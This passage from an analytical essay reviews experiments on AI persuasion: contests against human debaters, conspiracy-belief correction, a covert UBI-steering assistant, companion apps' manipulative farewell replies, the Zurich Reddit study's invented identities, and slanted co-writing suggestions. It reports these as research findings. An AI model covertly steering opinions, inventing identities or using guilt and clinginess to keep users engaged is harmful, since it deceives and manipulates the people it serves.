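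Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Their messages became 19% longer and contained about 50% more checkable claims. But they gained only about one point in persuasiveness, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

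The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 and needed about a minute and a half. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI could say more than a good debater in the same time, but it showed no obvious skill at choosing words that the debater lacked. The result therefore depends on the medium, because 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. The platform also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A doctor on the phone isn't limited by typing speed, and a friend can forward a good article. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's rules may have slowed people down, and they leave speech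 for later research.

People can move a slider without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether they would donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same company, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

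This result doesn't follow from the one on opinions. An earlier experiment with 14,779 UK adults, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), looked at real petitions and donations. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. For the charity test, they therefore told Claude to focus on what a small gift would achieve.

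In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone. On the policy questions, 2,782 people answered again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. A 1.9-point shift so long after one 14-minute conversation is surprising, but someone who wanted to change many people's minds for good would probably have to keep talking to them. Outside a paid study, people may not have such conversations at all, and eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

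The most important limit for the argument about personal networks, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, is that their persuaders and participants were strangers. They warn that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they cite the experiment on friends' texts about voting as evidence that relationships can make a message unusually effective. A mother with a question about a vaccine would be choosing between an assistant she may have used every day for a year and a sister she has known all her life, and the study included neither kind of relationship. A one-line message from her sister could be enough, because the mother already accepts her sister's judgement and doesn't need 37 facts from her.

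### Facts, tailoring or trust

An AI might persuade people because it gives them many facts, because it tailors its arguments to them, or because they trust it as a source. The contest provides good evidence for the first explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

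Costello and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of the AI's effect. In their first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to one of several versions of the same AI. But when they slowed the AI down, length, speed and number of claims all changed together, so any of these could have mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
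|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI gave no evidence, was clearly less persuasive. The AI instead used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think about the victims. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may be ordinary drift, since ratings in the second experiment's control group also fell slightly. People whose belief had weakened mostly mentioned facts and logic when they explained in their own words what had persuaded them.

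These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. They show that long replies, apparent neutrality and a friendly manner are not essential, but each could still contribute a little. Chen and colleagues raise another problem with such experiments. A model forbidden to use facts could become worse at conversation in general, which alone would make it less persuasive.

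The result for shorter replies seems to contradict the contest, where shorter messages eliminated the AI's lead. But the shorter replies still contained two-thirds as many claims as the standard ones, whereas the slowed-down AI made only a third as many as usual. The right fact may also matter more than the number of facts. Someone who believes the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave may only need to hear that it had a rod along the top.

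Chen and colleagues' results fit the quantity explanation less well. They had a language model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies, and heavy use of sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest link. That could be because a chatbot suggests a petition mainly to people who are already being persuaded. Most of their chatbots probably used plenty of facts, so their study is better evidence on whether extra facts help than on whether an AI could persuade without them.

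The evidence is consistent on messages customised for the individual but mixed on interactive ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their result on customisation matches the 0.4 points in the table of Hackenburg and colleagues' results, but their result on interaction fits less well with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation beats a written message by 41% or more. Costello and colleagues' second experiment falls in between, with a single message achieving an estimated 79% of a full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 100%).

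An AI can also tailor an argument by answering the reasons a person gives. Every version of Costello and colleagues' AI that could use evidence did this, even the one that sent a single message, so their experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain if everyone received the same good leaflet. In the trial on HPV vaccination, official leaflets did at least as well as a chatbot. Parents who hesitate over a vaccine may share a few common worries that a leaflet can address, whereas conspiracy theorists give reasons that few leaflet writers would anticipate.

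Trust in the source appears to help persuasion but not to be necessary. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about two points more persuasion. But people with fairly low trust still changed their belief by 10.7 points. *Just the Facts* describes a 2025 study by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which the AI was about as persuasive when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Suspicion of bias does more to reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less successful when they thought it was politically biased.

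Persuasion by facts still depends partly on trust, though. A believer who reads that burning jet fuel can weaken steel without melting it can't test that during the conversation. She takes the AI's word for it, even if she would tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI. In the contest, whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Commenting on the 2025 experiments in Scientific American, the philosopher Adina Roskies said that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". Premise 3 may therefore hold in a weaker form than Barnes imagined, in which users need not regard an AI as a trusted adviser as long as they don't check what it tells them.

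### Correcting false beliefs

If people respond to facts, an AI that supplies them should make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported this effect for conspiracy theories in 2024, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Belief in the conspiracies fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments. These effects were unusually large, and much the same two months later. Many psychologists had thought that argument could hardly change such beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy emotional needs or to fit in with a group.

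Costello and colleagues now suggest a simpler explanation, that believers rarely hear a good answer. A man who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center may have a dozen friends who disagree with him but know too little about structural steel to answer his points. A language model can usually answer a believer's points about almost any theory. Costello and colleagues argue that if this is why talking to a model works, a human who could supply comparable evidence might do about as well.

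The researchers also asked participants whether people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI reduced belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. The effect across all participants was 13 points, but the study was too small to establish that beliefs are harder to shift when friends share them. This is some of the best evidence that an AI can compete with a personal network. However, participants were alone at a computer, and the researchers measured their beliefs right after the conversation, before they had talked to those friends again.

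Costello and others have found that AI systems can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI. They add that AI persuasion should be compared with human advocacy, much of which is selective or misleading. In their contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so whether an AI would have left people better informed than a human depended on the model.

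## Whether a standing relationship adds to persuasion

A single conversation with an unfamiliar AI can change someone's mind, but according to premise 3, users accept claims partly because they trust the system that makes them. If so, an assistant the mother has used daily for a year should be able to change her beliefs more than it could have on the first day. Otherwise, a long relationship matters only because it gives the assistant more chances to talk to her.

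### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. John Zaller made this distinction central to his 1992 book on public opinion, and Velez and colleagues use it to explain the results of their eight-week experiment. The average effect of a message is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on those people. If a quarter of voters read a leaflet that moves its readers by four points, average opinion among all voters moves by one point.

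A relationship could help with either reception or acceptance. The mother will read a text from her sister within minutes, but she may throw away a leaflet from the health department without reading it. She also gives the text more credit than she would give the same words from a stranger. Her assistant already has her attention several times a day, though not necessarily about vaccines.

The two steps can also work against each other. People who follow politics closely receive the most political messages, but they have firm opinions and reject many of them. Velez and colleagues think that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably like this. A relationship might even make people less likely to accept a message. If a friend who has never mentioned politics suddenly starts promoting a cause, most of us would wonder why.

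Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee reception, so they mainly measure acceptance, and only acceptance of what an unfamiliar chatbot has to say.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit participants. Those who already had an AI assistant could bring a document listing their preferences, so that the new one would know something about them from the start. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose only slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, which suggests that participants became familiar with it but not close to it.

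The researchers then gave 1,422 of the 3,160 participants a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI). If a participant had no view, the researchers gave the assistant a side at random. They instructed it to wait until a conversation had already touched on a topic like jobs, money or taxes, then add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 participants kept the ordinary version, and 632 of them had the open conversation at the end. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

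UBI was a favourable topic for the persuader because few Americans have settled opinions on it and it fits into talk about work and bills more easily than abortion does. Even so, the covert effect was only about a tenth of the open conversation's (0.034 against 0.36 standard deviations). Surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

An obvious problem was that participants saw little about UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased assistant had seen it mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen, which raised that share to 60%. The assistant still raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly two mentions per person. When it did, the sentences that named UBI typically came to 54 words. An average participant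 therefore read perhaps 120 words of this kind in eight weeks, which takes about half a minute.

To find the effect on people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues corrected for exposure. Not every mention counted, because the assistant sometimes hedged so much that it didn't really argue its side. When it was supposed to oppose UBI, for example, it often listed the benefits first. Among people who completed the final survey, having the biased version raised the share who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole average effect must have come from that 51%:

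0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from 0 to 0.136, so even the upper end is well below 0.36. Rarity explains about a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and the remaining factor of five has to come from something about the messages or when people heard them.

Other results help explain this. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for UBI that person would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further than the other group's. More of the same brief remarks apparently didn't add to the effect, which may also have faded quickly. The corrected effect was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before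 the final survey, but only 0.09 when the window was a week. People chose when to talk about money, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

The two models behind the assistant were capable of persuading people, since they moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate experiment in which people had a full conversation about UBI. The most likely explanation for the small covert effect is that an aside in a conversation about something else is a weak form of argument, even when repeated often.

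This comparison can't show whether familiarity adds much to persuasion, because familiarity, secrecy, length and timing all changed together. Participants had used the biased assistant for months, while the open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside the survey. That chatbot had a whole conversation with them on the subject, right before they gave their answers.

In a pilot during the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant they were getting used to. It covertly argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. After nine weeks, the effect was about 0.03 and no longer detectable. Covert persuasion by a fairly familiar assistant can therefore work when the subject is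 certain to come up. But the pilot had no unfamiliar chatbot for comparison, so it also does not show whether familiarity adds to persuasion.

### Did trust make a difference?

Velez and colleagues compared people who had trusted the assistant before the biased version appeared with people who had not. Opinions moved by 0.060 standard deviations in the first group and 0.021 in the second. This is the pattern that premise 3 predicts, but if trust made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 38% of such experiments (p = 0.38).

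That p-value implies a plausible range for the gap of roughly −0.05 to 0.13, so trust could be very important, have no effect, or even make people a little harder to persuade. The experiment didn't randomly assign trust, so trusting people may also differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to arguments. We can be more confident that trusting people who got passing remarks moved much less than people who had the open conversation.

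Some users noticed that something was wrong. On a five-point scale, people with the biased assistant agreed slightly more than those with the ordinary one that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by similar amounts. But their trust in it did not measurably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A provider that tried this would risk losing some customers, though the study doesn't show that many would leave.

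The experiment may overstate what a company could do, because ordinary users aren't paid for ten conversations a week or given selected economic stories to start them off, and opinions on most political issues are harder to change than opinions on UBI. It may also understate it, because the hidden instruction was deliberately cautious, and a company could also train a model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive content, which may have put them on guard. The most serious limitation for the argument about personal networks is that four weeks is a short time to form a relationship, while Barnes's scenarios involve months of attachment to a companion or years of reliance on an assistant.

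### Five months with social media creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided bonds with human creators over a longer period in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2024 they recommended five new creators to most of them, matched to their interests, and tracked the participants until after the presidential election in November.

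The researchers randomly assigned people to three kinds of creators. The first made mostly political videos from a progressive, often partisan, point of view. The second made videos about things like food, fashion and celebrities, but had a paid fellowship to produce around ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on subjects such as health costs and climate change. The third almost entirely avoided politics and served as a comparison. Other people received no recommendations, or got progressive messages by text and email every two weeks.

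A recommendation alone had only a modest effect on viewing, so the researchers offered some participants $20 every two weeks for answering questions about their creators' videos. The questions covered non-political details so that the quiz itself wouldn't teach politics. People with this incentive watched 11 to 15 videos per creator over the study. The main results come from this group, with about 360 people assigned to each kind of creator.

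Both sets of progressive creators moved their viewers to the left. Around the election, these viewers' policy attitudes differed from those of people assigned to non-political creators by about 0.1 standard deviations. Part of this difference arose because the comparison group moved to the right, probably because the incentive led people to spend more time on platforms where conservative content was doing well. In January, when giving to charity, viewers of the progressive creators still favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more than either comparison group. Those assigned to the political creators were also several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The creators did not make people more likely to vote, protest or otherwise take part in politics.

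The two kinds of progressive creator had similar effects overall, but the mostly apolitical ones posted far less political content. An AI classifier labeled about 20% of their videos as political, compared with 77% for the political creators. If participants watched a typical mix, they saw about a dozen political videos from the mostly apolitical creators and about 50 from the political ones. Chmel and colleagues infer that the mostly apolitical creators probably had a much larger effect per political video.

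They attribute this to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and opinions moved furthest among people who felt most connected to their creators. That fits the idea of parasocial trust well, and the relationships had taken only a few months to form. But diminishing returns could also explain the difference per video. The first dozen political videos may produce most of the effect whoever makes them, and the next 40 may add little. The political creators would then have less effect per video even if viewers trusted them just as much. The videos also differed in subject and tone. And viewers who agree with a creator's politics tend to feel closer to the creator, so the link between connection and persuasion may exist partly because agreement strengthens connection.

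The text and email messages covered the same issues without a creator, which makes them a rough check on whether the messenger matters. They generally had smaller effects, but they also required much less attention than dozens of videos, so this comparison again cannot separate reception from acceptance.

Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower limit, because people who choose a creator should form stronger bonds than people paid $20 to watch one. That is plausible, but long-standing followers don't always accept a change of subject. The paper cites a 2025 study by Kim and York of people who had long been frequent commenters on certain Instagram influencers. When those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel-Hamas war broke out, their loyal followers withdrew.

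### Which of these a companion resembles

The two field experiments tested very different kinds of contact, so their results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The table compares both experiments with a companion app whose provider wanted to promote an opinion.

| | Covert assistant | Social media creators | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent speaker | A machine | A person with a face and a life | An invented character |
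| How the subject comes up | The user's question happens to allow it | The creator picks it and the viewer decides whether to watch | Either side can raise it |
| Dose | About 120 words in eight weeks | Roughly 12 to 50 short political videos in four and a half months | As much as the user will accept |
| Openness | Hidden | Visible, though viewers may not know who paid | Up to the provider |
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | About 0.1, compared with non-political creators | Unknown |

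Exposure time alone could explain the difference in effect, without any contribution from viewers' bond with the creators. The typical video lasted 53 seconds for the mostly apolitical creators and 88 seconds for the political ones. Viewers therefore watched about ten minutes of political material from the first group and over an hour from the second, compared with half a minute of reading from the assistant. The assistant may have been fairly persuasive for each minute of attention.

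A companion is closer to a creator in most respects. People choose it, often give it a face, and come back because they enjoy its company. Like the mostly apolitical creators, it rarely discusses politics, so an occasional opinion might seem sincere rather than part of a campaign. It also has a personality. A user may suspect bias if an assistant meant to be neutral starts praising UBI, but a companion playing a sarcastic former waitress can have views on welfare without seeming out of character.

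In other ways a companion is more like the assistant. People who come to talk about a bad day at work give it few openings to bring up immigration policy. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. A companion can change the subject more easily than an assistant can, but if it does so too often, the user may withdraw, as the influencers' followers did. A companion's life story is also fiction, whereas a creator has a human life that viewers can partly check. It isn't clear whether that matters to someone who has grown fond of the character.

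The creator experiment shows that a new, one-sided bond and a modest amount of political content can together move opinions in the real world. This makes Barnes's companion bot more plausible, but the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, far smaller than the influence she imagined. She imagined a bot about as influential as an opinionated partner.

### Friendly wording and repeated conversations

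Two smaller studies test individual parts of a relationship. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a friendly manner and references to the user's own life make advice more convincing. In the study, 407 people learned about an imaginary city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended a budget that set money aside to cover the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

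Every version of the assistant used the same prepared arguments. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The contextualised version said it would explain things in terms of the participant's background and drew analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Other participants got a version with both features or neither.

The assistant was most persuasive with neither warmth nor contextualisation. Adding either one made it less persuasive, and adding both made it only about as persuasive as the plain version. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and Yazan and colleagues found no clear difference between versions in how many did so. People who trusted the assistant more were more inclined to follow it, but neither feature worked by increasing trust. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about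 AI rated the assistant's competence lower but followed its advice more.

This is evidence against the idea that a provider can make people believe its product by adding friendly touches. It is weaker evidence about the effect of relationships. A compliment and an emoji from a new chatbot may feel like a sales technique, and most people would find it odd if a stranger used their love of baking to explain flood defences to them. Warmth from a friend means more because of the history they share.

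Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to experts. This is hard to establish from their design because the assistant spoke last and the experts could not reply. Many participants might have changed their minds just as readily if a second human expert had raised the same objections. The scenario was also fictional, so participants had no existing opinion to defend and no home at risk of flooding. The quiz questions on which people deferred to a chatbot that was always wrong were similar in this respect.

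Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied repeated conversations with AI in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In the Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks with the same AI model. The subject stayed the same each week and was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they held to their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views.

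Participants' convictions stayed fairly steady from week to week, so repeated conversations didn't gradually weaken them. People who trusted AI models more tended to report a larger change of opinion, as did those who were more agreeable, more outgoing or fonder of thinking hard. The last result is surprising because we might expect people who enjoy thinking hard to be the most difficult to influence. Their larger changes may reflect a willingness to reconsider rather than a weakness.

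The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Every participant talked to an AI, so there was no control group to show how opinions would have changed otherwise. Participants judged for themselves how much their opinions had changed, and those who trust AI may be quicker to credit it with influencing them. The website also offered ready-made replies, such as asking whether the AI was sure. Most products don't do this, and it may have made participants more sceptical. Like the gap between trusting and wary users in the UBI experiment, the link with trust gives some support to premise 3 but does not establish it.

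### Where the real-world persuasion is

Some writers think this research exaggerates the danger, because there is little sign of AI persuasion outside studies. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the experimental effects are real. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect if producing the messages were the main expense.

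In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, written after the US midterm elections, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) takes the argument further. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and that Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races, the opposite of what a late swing from Republican advertising would produce. Some campaigns tried chatbots that text with voters. In one of these, 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is about 17 to 34 long conversations per 10,000 voters.

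Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that had used its models. OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far each had spread, and none scored above 2. Some had resorted to generating replies to their own posts. Tadepalli thinks experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have agreed to pay attention and have no particular reason to distrust what they read.

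Parts of this case are weaker than they look. Most of the $187 million went to advertisements, not conversations, so their failure is little evidence about chatbots. An election result has many causes, and a half-point shift from AI messages would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and successful ones might be harder to catch. This last point calls for caution, since it could be used to explain away any amount of missing evidence.

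Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, gives a more substantial reply in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), which suggests that experiments may also underestimate how persuasive AI is, because ethics rules keep researchers from letting it lie freely. The main example is a covert study by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated written arguments of the same type.

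The Reddit study showed successful persuasion in a real-world setting, but the people on that forum had asked to hear counterarguments, so they were again already willing to listen. Linch is also wary of AI's lead over charity canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), because the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional in persuasive ability. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), argues that AI is reasonably likely to pass the best humans soon, so the lack of visible effects may not last.

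The most important reply to Simon and Tadepalli, for personal networks, is that they mainly describe strangers who have to compete for attention. A voter who ignores a campaign's text message may open an assistant ten times on the same day. If attention is scarce, a provider with hundreds of millions of regular users has more of it than any campaign could buy. In that sense, the sceptics' argument makes a standing relationship look more valuable.

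The UBI experiment limits this reply, because the biased assistant had its users' attention every week and could still seldom steer them to the intended subject. But the experiment tested the hardest case for a persuader, an opinion that users hadn't asked about. The mother who asks whether the MMR vaccine is safe raises the subject herself, wants a full answer and will read all of it, so a slant in that answer would reach everyone who asked. Political questions seem to be rare by comparison, since only 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the midterm elections, even as those elections approached. The scarcity of political persuasion is therefore only modestly reassuring about health, money or family matters, where people come with questions.

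### An experiment with people's own companions

None of these studies tested what happens when an AI companion tries to change the mind of someone who has cared about it for a year. The experiment with friends' texts about voting couldn't separate the friend's influence from the message's.

A better test would recruit adults who have talked to the same AI companion on most days for at least six months. They would agree beforehand that an AI might try to change their opinion on some topic over the next few months, and the researchers would explain everything at the end. The topics should be harmless, such as how a city should charge for parking, and should include some that people have firm views on and some they have never thought about.

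Researchers can't randomly assign someone a bond that takes a year to form, but they can randomly assign who delivers a message. Some participants would hear an argument from their own AI companion. Others would hear the same points, at the same length, from a new chatbot running on the same model with the same notes about their life. A control group would talk to their companions about something else. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the relationship adds to acceptance. To study reception, researchers could let some companions raise the subject only when it seemed natural, then record how often they did and how users responded.

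The effect might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 1,570 people in each. Around 400 in each might be enough if people's earlier answers predicted their later ones as well as they did in the UBI experiment. The researchers should ask participants again after a month, when they have had time to mention the subject to friends. They would probably also need a provider's cooperation, since outsiders can't easily change what an existing companion says.

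The results would apply only to people who choose to have companions, who may be unusually open to them. But if these people accepted the argument much more readily from their own companion, that would be the first direct support for Barnes's concern. If the newcomer were just as persuasive, the companion's advantage would come from how often people listen to it, and regulators could learn much of what they need by monitoring what it talks about.

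## Manipulation, and who could steer a trusted assistant

According to premise 4, an AI system's answers can lean against the user's interest by design or by accident. For this to happen by design, someone must want to steer the system and be able to do so without losing too much. Steering people isn't always wrong. For example, a health service's chatbot may encourage vaccination. It therefore matters what makes influence manipulative.

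### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Suppose the mother's assistant gets her to agree to the MMR vaccine. If it threatened to report her to her son's school, it coerced her. Coercion makes a choice worse for the person, and she would understand why she gave in. If it invented a study, it deceived her, because it gave her a false belief. If it convinced her by explaining the real evidence, it used rational persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* counts rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion, and deception as one kind of manipulation.

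Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation includes. On one account, which the review takes from Daniel Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden influence. People who discover it afterwards feel "played" and can't make sense of their own change of mind. Others think manipulation bypasses reason, for example by triggering a feeling instead of giving the person something to weigh. It can also mean exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or an inability to check a claim. These accounts often agree about whether a particular case is manipulation, but not always.

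| | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant gives only the true facts that favour one side | Yes, if the user expects a balanced answer | No, she weighs real evidence | Yes, if she can't tell what is missing |
| A companion says it will be sad if the user leaves | No, though the commercial motive may be | Partly, but a friend's sadness can be a good reason to stay | Yes, if she is lonely or hates to seem rude |
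| An assistant recommends a product because the seller paid | Yes, unless a label makes this clear | No, if the product's merits are real | Yes, if she can't compare the products herself |
| An assistant flatters the user into a true belief | Often | Yes | Yes, her wish for approval |

A barrister also gives only the facts that favour one side, but people don't usually call that manipulation, because the jury knows whom the barrister represents and will hear from the other side. The mother expects her assistant to be neutral, so the same selection of facts can be fair in a courtroom and manipulative on her phone. An account that defines manipulation only as bypassing reason can't explain this difference.

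The companion's expression of sadness is a hard case for the hidden-influence account because the user can see the appeal. It is also deceptive if the companion has no feelings. Even if the companion does have feelings, the provider may have trained it to express them when doing so keeps a customer online.

Flattery is the hardest case because the result is good. Suppose the assistant tells the mother that intelligent, caring parents like her always vaccinate, and she agrees. Her son is safer and she believes something true. But the flattery that changed her mind had nothing to do with the vaccine, so someone who opposes vaccination could use flattery to change it back.

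A definition that combines these accounts and includes deception covers all four cases. Many definitions also require an intention to manipulate, and it isn't clear that software can have one. This matters less for deliberate steering, where a campaign manager or company executive has the intention.

### When users say goodbye

Most companion apps earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app and say goodbye, repeating this 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation in an average of 37% of cases, with PolyBuzz at 59% and Chai at 14%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit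 corporation, never did this.

These figures don't show that anyone at the companies planned the replies. Users create the characters on Character.ai, for example, and a model trained on romantic fiction may produce a clingy goodbye without being told to. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye, which Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

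| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

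The researchers' analysis pointed to curiosity as the reason people stayed after the promise of one more thing, and to anger after most of the other replies. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Many were just being polite. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. One, whose arm the character had grabbed, said they might be back after eight.

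Promising one more thing worked best, and it worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of chat. The tactic doesn't seem to need a bond, although ten extra minutes would hardly create one. An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and these experiments did not measure beliefs, but they show that one well-timed line can get people to put off something they have just decided to do.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

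Slanted writing suggestions can be harder to notice than a farewell appeal. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had secretly set it to favour one side.

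Participants with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side in any given sentence. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinions the other way, and both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations.

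Laziness can't explain all of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even people who spent four to six minutes on their post leaned towards the assistant's side. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Participants took the survey minutes after writing, so the shift in their opinions may not have lasted. Writing an argument can also persuade the person who writes it, which may partly explain the shift.

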